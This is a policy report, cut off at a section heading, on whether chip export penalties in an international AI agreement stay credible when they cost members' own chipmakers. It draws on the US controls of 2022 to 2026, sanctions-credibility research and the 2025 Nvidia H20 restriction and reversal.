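# Do chip penalties stay credible when they cost the members' own firms?

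## Chip export controls and their use as a penalty

An export control is a rule that bars firms from selling certain goods abroad without written government permission, called an export licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the most powerful chips used for artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and decides licences.

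People who want an international agreement on AI often propose using chip export controls as a penalty. Countries inside the agreement (members) would refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that stayed out (an outsider), to pressure it to join. Such a refusal, threatened or carried out, is a chip penalty. The members' own companies would lose sales, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for an end to the penalty. An outsider that expects the lobbying to succeed has little reason to join. The US controls on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, are a real case of a government restricting sales by one of its own country's companies.

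### The chips and the firms that make them

Training or running an AI model mainly involves multiplying matrices, which means multiplying an enormous number of pairs of numbers and adding the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands at once. GPUs were first used for video games, but this ability made them standard equipment for AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that do only this multiply-and-add work, and its rivals had no equivalent for some years.

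Nvidia's rivals have since partly caught up. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the best data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year. In 2017 Nvidia's chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's on 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI. By 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia still kept its dominant position, partly because so many developers write for its software platform, CUDA, which works better and has wider support than the alternatives.

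Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The fast memory beside the processor comes mostly from Korean and American producers. A competitor would have to replace all of these suppliers, and China has done so only on a small scale. China's shortage is mainly one of quantity. Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, falls only a little short of Nvidia's H200 on paper, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027.

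Governments that want to control AI turn to chips partly because the supply is concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that distinguish computing power from data and algorithms. Large training runs use so much electricity that others can detect them. Suppliers can deny computing power to particular buyers. Regulators can also measure it, which lets them set thresholds.

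### How an export licence works

BIS draws that line with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Multiplying by the number of bits puts different formats on one scale, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers scores the same for both. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

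A chip that performs 1,000 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 1,000 × 8, or 16,000. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have about that much, based on a TechCrunch calculation, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 750 of either chip add up to 12 million TPP. Their TPP is the same because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, its top chip of 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The H200 therefore has roughly 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which puts the H20 near 2,400. BIS has set its main threshold at 4,800 since 2022, so the H100 and H200 have more than three times the threshold TPP and the H20 has about half.

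If a chip is over the threshold, the exporter then has to check the destination and the buyer. Until November 2026 the licence requirement covered exports to about 40 countries, plus companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The headquarters rule stops a Chinese company from avoiding the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Germany.

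If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with other government agencies. The outcome depends heavily on BIS's published review policy for the destination. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), applications to sell to China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS refuses them unless the applicant can show a good reason for an exception. Applications for the remaining covered countries generally get a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in a place subject to the presumption of denial. BIS reviews some applications case by case, with no stated presumption either way. For some weaker chips, the seller can instead notify BIS and ship if it hears no objection within 25 days.

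The H200 shows what a change of review policy can do. Until January 2026 an application to sell it to China met a presumption of denial. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, to case-by-case review. The threshold for needing a licence stayed where it was. To get the gentler review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

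- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what US customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its users, including those who reach the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country.

BIS estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when the outcome is not settled in advance. By the same reasoning, the old policy had been preventing sales that officials never had to refuse, because companies did not apply.

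BIS made this change in a final rule that took effect on the day of publication. The law governing export controls allowed it to skip advance notice and public comment, so a control of this kind is easy to loosen. The agency can repeal it, soften the review policy (as it did here), grant more licences, or put less effort into catching violations. Any such loosening of a penalty already announced or in force counts as a relaxation.

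### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It argued that China wanted the chips to train AI models that would help it build weapons and surpass the United States militarily. A chip needed a licence if it both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's two leading products, the A100 and the H100.

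Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, a seller could avoid them by making a chip that met just one. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were nearly the same as its restricted chips but had slower connections to other chips. (The H800 was also slower at high-precision scientific arithmetic, which matters little for AI.) Slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did so with a few thousand H800s by rearranging the computation to send less data between chips.

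The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023, after finding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. It dropped the connection-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own for a chip to be controlled. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers might assemble a large machine out of many small chips. For example, four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would together match an H100, though each is below the 4,800 threshold. The new rule controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, so it would cover these chips if each had an area of 500 square millimetres, and therefore a density of 8.

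A lower tier covered less powerful data-centre chips, and its limits largely explain the H20's design. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 fell into this tier if its density was 1.6 or more. Even a chip at the bottom of that range would need an area above 1,500 square millimetres to stay out, well beyond the largest piece that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Below 2,400 the density limit doubled to 3.2, so a chip of about 750 square millimetres could pass. The strongest product that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence was therefore a large chip with a TPP a little under 2,400. Nvidia sold the H20, which fit that description, in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one.

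In November 2026 BIS extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. By then the H200 trade that BIS had opened in January had stalled. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

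### What a club agreement is

Many international agreements suffer from free-riding. If most countries agree to hold back on some dangerous kind of AI development, a country that refuses to sign still gets the added safety without holding back itself. In a club agreement, members share some benefit only among themselves or penalize nonmembers, to give even a country that cares only about itself a reason to join.

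Suppose a country would lose 10 by complying with an agreement, in whatever unit its government uses, and 15 by being cut off from advanced chips. It does better to join. The safety it gains from other countries' restraint doesn't affect the choice, because it gets that safety either way. Now suppose it expects the members to give in before long, or another supplier to step in, and so expects to lose only half as much from the cutoff. The expected loss is then 7.5, less than the 10 it would lose by complying, so it stays out. Its choice depends on the loss it expects, however severe the announced penalty.

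Chip denial suits a club in some ways. Few countries can supply the best chips, so a small group could hurt outsiders by refusing to sell to them, and access to the same chips can reward members. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls the US controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield has also proposed an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

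A club that refuses to export creates domestic opponents of the penalty, whereas a tariff on outsiders' goods creates domestic supporters because it raises revenue and shields the club's own producers from competition. Export controls also tend to weaken as outsiders learn to make the product themselves. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. Ansari likewise thinks the period in which chip production is concentrated enough to control is getting shorter.

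### How far the US controls resemble a treaty penalty

The United States adopted its chip controls to slow a rival, so denying that rival chips is itself the goal. A treaty penalty is meant to get a country to join, and it works best when members never have to carry it out. The United States therefore has a reason to maintain its controls that treaty members might lack, and if it relaxes them anyway under commercial pressure, that is a bad sign for penalties meant only to persuade. But treaty members would have a reason to keep a penalty in place that the United States lacked, because relaxing it would put the whole agreement at risk.

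The aim of export controls also affects their timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the short notice it gave in 2022 by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. A club cannot avoid that problem as easily, because a threat has to be public before it can change anyone's mind, and the outsider can stockpile in the meantime.

There was also no agreement Beijing could have signed to end the controls on China. The conditions that BIS attached to H200 sales in 2026 apply to the exporter and the buyer, not the Chinese government. The United States came closest to forming a club with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, destinations willing to adopt certain safety and security measures would have received access to the most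 advanced American models and to large clusters of chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody found out whether the offer would have attracted members.

The controls were also set by one government, which could tighten or loosen them without asking anyone. Treaty members would have to answer to one another and worry about backfill, where a supplier in another country takes over the sales that a member has refused.

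The American controls do resemble a treaty penalty in that the government's own leading firm loses the sales. The government faced pressure over this early on. In a comment on BIS's 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would hurt American industry and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that "create an unlevel playing field for U.S. products and companies". It published the reply in October 2023, in the same document that took the A800 and the H800 off the Chinese market.

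## When a costly threat is believed

A threat to cut off a country's chip supply can influence its government only if the government believes it. Economists and political scientists have studied the credibility of military threats and economic sanctions since the Cold War. They call the country making the threat the sender and the country receiving it the target. A threat is credible when the target expects the sender to carry it out and keep it up, because doing so will still be in the sender's interest when the time comes.

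### The trouble with carrying out a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* why a threat worth making may not be worth carrying out. A sender makes a threat to change what the target does. If the target defies it, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out may bring the sender nothing but losses.

Most theories of sanctions assume the same sequence of moves, according to Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). The sender threatens to cut off some trade unless the target meets a demand. The target then complies or refuses. If it refuses, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions.

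Suppose a member of an AI agreement would gain 20 if an outsider joined. The member would lose 8 by refusing to sell the outsider chips, and 3 by threatening to refuse and then backing down. If the outsider stayed out, the member would back down and lose 3 instead of 8. The outsider can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the threat. If the member would lose only 2 by refusing, it would carry out the threat, and the outsider would have to take it seriously.

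Schelling's remedy was for the sender to give up its freedom to back down. It can publicly stake its reputation on following through, or hand the decision to an agent without authority to relent. It can also divide a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the early ones shows what will happen with the rest. The US chip controls do little of this, since BIS can easily loosen them.

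If each government knew exactly what the other stood to gain and lose, and they could divide any demand into smaller ones, nobody would impose sanctions. The target would give in to a threat, or the sender would know it wouldn't and not make one. Drezner traces the usual explanations for why governments do impose sanctions to James Fearon's work on why states go to war. One side may hide how determined it is, the sides may not trust each other to honour a bargain, or the issue may be impossible to split. But Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues write in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that researchers still have no convincing answer to why governments use sanctions.

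For a chip penalty, hidden determination is probably the most important of these. An outsider cannot see how much a member's government values the agreement relative to its chipmakers' sales.

### What a government weighs

A government that has cut off an outsider has to decide, again and again, whether to keep the penalty or relax it. The condition below is this report's own simplification and does not come from the research literature. The government keeps the penalty if

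S + B > (w × L) + O

where

- S is the security gain from keeping the penalty;
- B is the cost of backing down in public;
- L is the loss to the government's own firms;
- w is the political weight the government gives to that loss (at w = 1, a dollar of the firms' losses counts the same as a dollar of security);
- O is whatever anyone offers for relaxing the penalty, such as money from the firms or a concession from the outsider in another dispute.

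Suppose S is 50, B is 10, L is 40 and w is 1.2, and nobody offers anything. The left side is 60 and the right side is 48, so the government keeps the penalty. An offer worth 15 would raise the right side to 63, and the government would relax the penalty. It would also do so if w rose to 1.6 instead, because the right side would then be 64.

Backfill can make a threat lose its credibility even if the lobbying stays the same. If a foreign supplier replaces half of the refused chips, S might fall to 25, which leaves 35 on the left. The member's own firms still lose 40, because their former customer now buys elsewhere.

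The United States had a large S because its aim was to deny China the chips. A treaty member that mainly wants the outsider to join has a smaller S, so it needs a larger B to hold out. The risk to the whole agreement could provide that larger B.

The condition also has to hold for as long as the outsider can wait. S may shrink as the outsider learns to make its own chips, while the firms keep losing sales every quarter.

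### Why chipmakers out-lobby the people a penalty protects

Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* explains why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a penalty costs one chipmaker $5 billion a year in profit and gives 300 million people extra safety worth $10 billion in total. The country comes out ahead. But each person's share is about $33, and one person's letter to a legislator would hardly affect the outcome, so most people do nothing. The chipmaker keeps almost everything its lobbying wins, so it has reason to spend heavily on it.

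An international agreement makes this worse, because part of the added safety goes to people in other countries, who have no vote in the country that bears the loss. But some organised interests may want the penalty to stay, such as AI companies that compete with the outsider's companies and domestic customers waiting for the same chips.

*Protection for Sale*, a 1994 paper by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, models how lobbying affects trade policy. In the model, each organised industry offers the government a contribution that depends on which policy it chooses. The government picks the policy that maximises total contributions plus *a* times the public's welfare, where *a* measures how much the government cares about the public. If each industry's offers reflect what the policies are worth to it, the government in effect gives a weight of 1 + *a* to a dollar belonging to an organised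 group and a weight of *a* to anyone else's dollar.

One way to interpret w is as the ratio of the two weights. If *a* is 1, a dollar lost by the organised industry counts twice as much as a dollar lost by anyone else, and if *a* is 10, it counts 1.1 times as much. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on US trade barriers in 1999 and estimated that the government gave welfare many times the weight of contributions, which would put w close to 1.

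If that finding also holds for export controls, lobbying alone would rarely defeat a penalty with a large and obvious security gain. But the security gain from denying chips is neither obvious nor easy to measure, while the chipmaker can see its loss in its accounts. Lobbyists can therefore also try to lower officials' estimate of S by persuading them that the penalty achieves little.

### Why a tariff is easier to keep up

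William Nordhaus's 2015 paper *Climate Clubs* is the best-known proposal for a club agreement. Under it, countries that agree to a minimum carbon price would charge a uniform tariff on all goods from countries that stay out. In his simulations without a penalty, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. With small tariffs, a large club that made deep cuts became stable.

A modest tariff can leave the country that imposes it better off. Suppose a large country imports 100 units of a product at $10 each, then imposes a $1 tariff. Its customers buy less, and foreign sellers cut their price to $9.40 to limit their lost sales. Customers now pay $10.40 and buy 90 units. They lose $36 by paying 40 cents more per unit, and about $2 from the purchases they gave up. The treasury collects $90, so the country gains $52 at the foreign sellers' expense.

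A larger tariff eventually does harm because it shrinks the trade it taxes. If prices and quantities in the example keep responding in the same proportions, the gain peaks at a tariff of $3.75 and disappears at $7.50. Retaliation by the other country could eliminate it much sooner. As long as there is a gain, L in the condition above is negative, and the government would want to keep the tariff even without a security benefit.

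A refusal to export brings in no revenue, and the chipmaker loses its whole profit on the chips it would have sold. The nearest equivalent to Nordhaus's tariff would be a tax on chip exports, which would raise money but still let the outsider get the chips. But a refusal could hurt the outsider far more than a small tariff would, so it could support a more demanding agreement, provided the outsider believed that the members would keep refusing.

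### What the outsider expects

An outsider that cares only about its own costs joins if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the members enforce the penalty, H is the harm it would suffer and C is the cost of joining. Suppose H is 100 and C is 60. The outsider then joins if it thinks enforcement is more than 60% likely.

To keep things simple, suppose the penalty depends on one member, which sells most of the chips. The outsider doesn't know what kind of government it faces. A firm government enforces 90% of the time and a soft one 30% of the time. The outsider thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the government is firm, so its estimate of p is

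(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78

The expected harm is 78, more than the 60 it would cost to join, so the outsider joins.

Now suppose that, before deciding, the outsider sees the same government announce a penalty against another country and then reverse it. A firm government does this 10% of the time and a soft one 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new belief that the government is firm:

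(0.8 × 0.1) / [(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.7)] = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36

With that belief, the estimate of p falls to about 0.52 and the expected harm to about 52, and the outsider stays out. Only the outsider's opinion of the government has changed, since the penalty would hurt as much as before.

One reversal greatly lowers the outsider's belief that the government is firm here, because firm governments rarely reverse themselves. Enforcement raises that belief less, because soft governments also enforce some of the time. A reversal divides the odds that the government is firm by seven, while an enforcement only triples them. If the government enforced its next penalty, the expected harm would recover to about 68, which would be enough for the outsider to join, but the outsider's belief that the government was firm would be only 0.63. Bringing that belief back above 0.8 would take a second enforcement.

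A government with a better record can still be believed after one reversal. If the outsider had started out 95% sure the government was firm, one reversal would have cut the expected harm only to about 74, and the outsider would still have joined. A second reversal would have cut it to about 47. A harsher penalty also helps. With H at 120, the expected harm after one reversal would be about 62, so the outsider would join.

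The example also shows that part of B, the cost of backing down, is the loss of outsiders that would otherwise have joined.

### Does the cost to the sender help or hurt?

Researchers disagree about how a country's losses from its own sanctions affect its credibility. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, studied how one country gets others to join it in imposing sanctions. Using game theory, case studies and a statistical analysis of 99 sanctions cases, she found that credibility depended mainly on the involvement of international institutions and the leading country's willingness to bear heavy costs. The reasoning is that only a determined government will accept large losses.

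In *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, Bapat and Kwon (2014) model a government that has announced sanctions and must enforce them against its own firms. Strict enforcement risks losing the firms' market share to foreign competitors, but without it the firms can keep trading and the target suffers little. They conclude that governments often have reason to under-enforce.

Drezner (2000) found a similar problem among groups of countries. His results suggest that enforcement is the main obstacle to joint sanctions, and that bargaining over whether to cooperate matters much less. Private firms evade the sanctions for profit, and governments that agreed to them go back to trading with the target.

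The worked example shows both effects. If a penalty cost the sender nothing, soft governments would presumably enforce it as often as firm ones, say 90% of the time. The expected harm would then be 90 from the start, and nobody would learn anything from seeing it enforced. Because the penalty is costly, soft governments enforce it only 30% of the time, and the expected harm starts at 78. One enforcement raises it to about 85. Further enforcements would bring it closer to 90 but never above it.

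On these assumptions, the cost weakens the threat, and proof of determination makes up only part of the loss. That favours Bapat and Kwon's argument when only the penalty is at stake. Martin's argument is stronger when the audience is judging something else, such as whether the leading sender will stand by its partners when things get harder. A member that had given up billions in chip sales would have given its allies evidence of its commitment that a costless penalty could not provide.

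The two views also concern different moments. A sender gets credit only for losses it has visibly accepted. A government that announces a costly ban and then quietly licenses the sales gives up little, and it damages its reputation if others notice. For outsiders, licences and shipments are therefore a much better guide than the size of a chipmaker's potential losses.

### The evidence from past sanctions

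If a chip penalty worked perfectly, it would never be used, because the outsider would join before any member had refused it a chip. Drezner argues that threats that work without being carried out have distorted research on sanctions. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the dataset that most researchers used, and found that 34% of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 succeeded. Robert Pape reassessed their cases and put the figure at 5%. But only five of the 116 cases in the dataset ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer and his co-authors counted four of those five as complete successes. Successful threats can easily go unrecorded, since the target doesn't want to be seen giving in and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally.

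Drezner therefore turned to disputes in which US officials follow a formal procedure for making threats, which leaves a public record. He combined three existing collections of US cases, covering trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. He counted a case as a success only if the target did what it had promised.

| Dispute over | Cases that ended at the threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
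|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Of the 195 cases, 69% ended without sanctions, and these were more successful than the rest. For trade barriers, the difference in success falls just short of statistical significance at the 10% level, and seven labour cases are too few to show much. In many of the environmental cases where the United States imposed sanctions, the target changed its behaviour within days, once it realised the threat was real.

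The difference in success rates doesn't mean that carrying out a threat is a mistake, because the governments that end up under sanctions are largely the ones that were determined to resist. Drezner also concedes there may be a bias in the other direction, because officials sometimes decide against a threat they expect to fail.

These results apply only partly to chips. The trade cases arose under Section 301 of US trade law, which the United States usually enforces with tariffs. In the labour cases, the United States threatened to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries. Much of Drezner's evidence therefore concerns import restrictions, the type of penalty that costs the sender least, and is less informative about a refusal to export.

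The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers a wider range of cases. Its creators built it partly to test whether threats work better than sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes the enlarged version. The researchers searched news archives and indexes for possible cases, summarized each one that qualified, and had coders fill in the variables from the summaries. They found 1,412 cases, of which 845 reached sanctions and 567 involved only threats. The United States was the main sender in just over 48% of all cases.

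In the TIES dataset, a measure counts as a sanction only if it aims to change the target's policies. The US chip controls fit that definition awkwardly because they came with no demand that Beijing could have met, although the dataset lists "deny strategic materials" among its issues.

The success rate in TIES depends heavily on the definition of success. Morgan and colleagues count 384 cases in which the target gave in fully or partly, which is 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as well raises the total to 576, or 56% of the cases with a known outcome. Of these successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. The success rate was therefore about 46% in cases that never went beyond a threat and 37% in those in which sanctions were imposed. Threats also did better than imposed sanctions in Drezner's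 sample, but the gap there was 25 percentage points, compared with 9 in TIES.

In TIES, 51% of sanctions by several countries succeeded under the strict definition, compared with 31% of those by a single country. Some of that gap may exist because countries find it easier to recruit partners for disputes they are likely to win. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) found that the involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target both still predicted success when they varied the statistical model. The result on institutions agrees with half of Martin's conclusion, and the result on costs fits the point that H has to be large.

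Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) examined US sanction threats from 1971 to 2000 to test whether targets reacted to how the United States had treated other countries that had resisted. It found strong evidence that a target was less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat, and weaker evidence that a target was more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions. The worked example has the same asymmetry, though weaker statistical evidence doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect.

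Scholars of military crises dispute whether reputations work this way. Some historical research found that leaders such as Hitler in the 1930s did not discuss their opponents' past behaviour when judging whether those opponents would stand firm. *What American Credibility Myth?*, in War on the Rocks, argues that past behaviour can shape a leader's estimate without coming up in discussion. A reply, also in War on the Rocks, objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's statistical work on this question measured whether a country had won or lost its previous dispute, not what other countries thought of its willingness to fight. Peterson's test avoids part of this problem because it looks at whether the United States followed through, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a distracted administration, led the United States to back down and also encouraged the next target to resist.

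Reputation also matters less if governments change. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) uses a model of military disputes to show that a state's past conduct stops influencing later challengers when its resolve is very likely to differ from one dispute to the next. But a moderate chance of change gives states more reason to build a reputation, because they can still rely on it if their resolve later weakens.

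In the worked example, suppose the outsider thinks there is an even chance that a new government has taken over since the reversal, and is 80% sure that a new government would be firm. Its belief that it faces a firm government would then be about 0.58 instead of 0.36, and the expected harm would be about 65, so it would join despite the reversal. How much an outsider should infer from the 2025 US reversal on the H20 therefore depends partly on whether it expects the next administration to treat chip sales the same way.

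## The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20: its cost and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration, citing national security, stopped Nvidia, the country's leading chip firm, from selling the H20 to China without a licence. In July, while Nvidia was lobbying against the restriction, the administration promised the company licences, and it issued the first ones in August. How much this should worry anyone designing a chip penalty depends on what the restriction cost and why the government relaxed it.

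### From the April notice to the August licences

American politicians began to press for a restriction after the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had H20s among its chips, released a surprisingly good chatbot in January 2025. In February two senators, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley, jointly called for export controls on the H20. Chinese companies stockpiled H20s in preparation for a ban, buying $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, according to an article in The Information cited in WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR story. Much of that was probably still undelivered, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales from late January to 9 April.

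NPR's unnamed sources said the White House put the new controls on hold in early April, when they were nearly ready after months of preparation. The decision came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. One source said the White House paused the plan after Nvidia promised new investment in American AI data centres.

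The reprieve lasted only days. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) said in a stock market filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connecting to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials told the company they were worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. TrendForce reported that the Commerce Department introduced similar licensing rules for the MI308, the chip that Nvidia's rival AMD sold in China.

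The restriction was based on bandwidth, unlike the 2023 rules, which relied on total processing performance (TPP). The H20 has a low TPP but fast memory, which matters for inference (running a finished model). A model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so memory often limits the speed.

The licence requirement was not formally a ban, but when Nvidia disclosed it, nobody outside the government knew how many licences officials would grant, if any, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, published by Fidelity. Officials granted none until August.

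Huang spent the spring trying to change the decision. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and cultivated allies in the White House, according to the New York Times article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. In July he met Trump in the Oval Office. A few days later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced it would resume H20 sales to China. It said it was applying for licences and the government had assured it that the licences would be granted soon.

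Three weeks later Nvidia still had no licences and was complaining about the delay. According to a Financial Times account relayed by The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, Huang met Trump again on a Wednesday in early August, and BIS began to issue licences within two days. The South China Morning Post reported that it was unclear how many BIS had issued, to which customers, or for how much. American officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales.

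The licences led to almost no trade. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in late August that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under them. Sales under the licences had reached about $50 million by the autumn, according to Nvidia's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2025). By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

### What the restriction cost Nvidia and AMD

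Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its first quarter of fiscal 2026 ended on 27 April 2025, less than three weeks after the notice. Nvidia (2025) gave the following figures in its results for that quarter:

| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales before the restriction | $4.6 billion | Revenue that Nvidia kept |
| H20 orders it could not ship by 27 April | $2.5 billion | Lost revenue |
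| H20 sales it expected to lose from May to July | About $8 billion | Lost revenue (a forecast) |
| Charge for stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | Costs it did not expect to recover |

The charge is an accounting loss. A company records unsold chips as assets, at roughly what they cost to make. If it no longer expects to sell them, it reduces their recorded value, here to zero, and reports the reduction as a loss. Nvidia's charge also covered supplies it had committed to buy for H20s it would no longer make. In an April filing, before the quarter ended, Nvidia had estimated the charge at up to $5.5 billion.

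Nvidia lost $10.5 billion in revenue over the two quarters. Adding the $4.5 billion charge, for a total loss of $15 billion, would count some costs twice. Suppose a chip costs $30 to make and sells for $100. If the government blocks the sale before Nvidia makes the chip, Nvidia loses the $70 profit. If it blocks the sale afterwards and nobody else wants the chip, Nvidia loses the $70 profit and the $30 it has already spent. Those add up to the $100 in lost revenue, so adding a $30 charge would count the $30 twice.

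Nvidia's loss on the $10.5 billion of lost H20 sales was between the profit it would have made on them and the full amount. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, would have been 71.3% that quarter without the charge. If the H20 earned the same margin, the lost gross profit was about $7.5 billion. Nvidia had already paid for or ordered a lot of stock, so its loss before tax was probably closer to $10.5 billion. That stock may also have been meant for later sales, which these figures don't include. A Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025) gave Nvidia's estimate of the lost revenue as $15 billion, presumably over a longer period.

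These were large sums to lose over one product in one country, but Nvidia could afford them. The charge reduced its profit for the quarter by about $3.7 billion after tax, and Nvidia still earned $18.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. Over the two quarters, the lost H20 revenue was about a tenth of what Nvidia would otherwise have taken in.

The forecast loss of $8 billion in one quarter probably also overstates what the H20 would have earned in normal times. Nvidia's revenue from China for all its products was $17 billion in the whole year to January 2025. Chinese companies were ordering unusually large numbers of H20s because they feared a ban, so some of the lost revenue would have come from orders placed only because buyers expected the restriction.

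China's share of Nvidia's revenue had also been shrinking. It fell from about 26% in the year to January 2022, before the first controls on AI chips, to about 17% two years later and 13% in the year to January 2025. Revenue from China rose from about $7 billion to $17 billion over those three years, but sales elsewhere grew much faster. In the quarter to July 2025, with no H20 sales to China, the share was 6%. These figures are based on customers' billing locations, which are a rough guide to where chips end up. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, notes that Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore that quarter, although almost all of those products went elsewhere.

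AMD lost less in dollars than Nvidia. In April it warned of charges of up to about $800 million on the MI308, and in May it estimated that the rule would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion, or about 6% of its 2024 revenue. China accounted for 24% of its 2024 revenue, mostly from products that the rule did not affect.

Investors appear to have valued the Chinese market at far more than two quarters' sales. On the day after Nvidia's July announcement, its shares rose 4% and AMD's rose 7%. Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion, so the rise added about $160 billion to its value, 15 times the H20 revenue lost in the two quarters. Some of the rise may have had other causes, but if even half of it reflected the reversal, shareholders were hoping for more than H20 sales, perhaps including permission to sell better chips later. Huang encouraged such hopes in August, when he called China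 a $50 billion opportunity for that year if Nvidia could compete there with better products than the H20.

### Whether Nvidia could have sold the chips elsewhere

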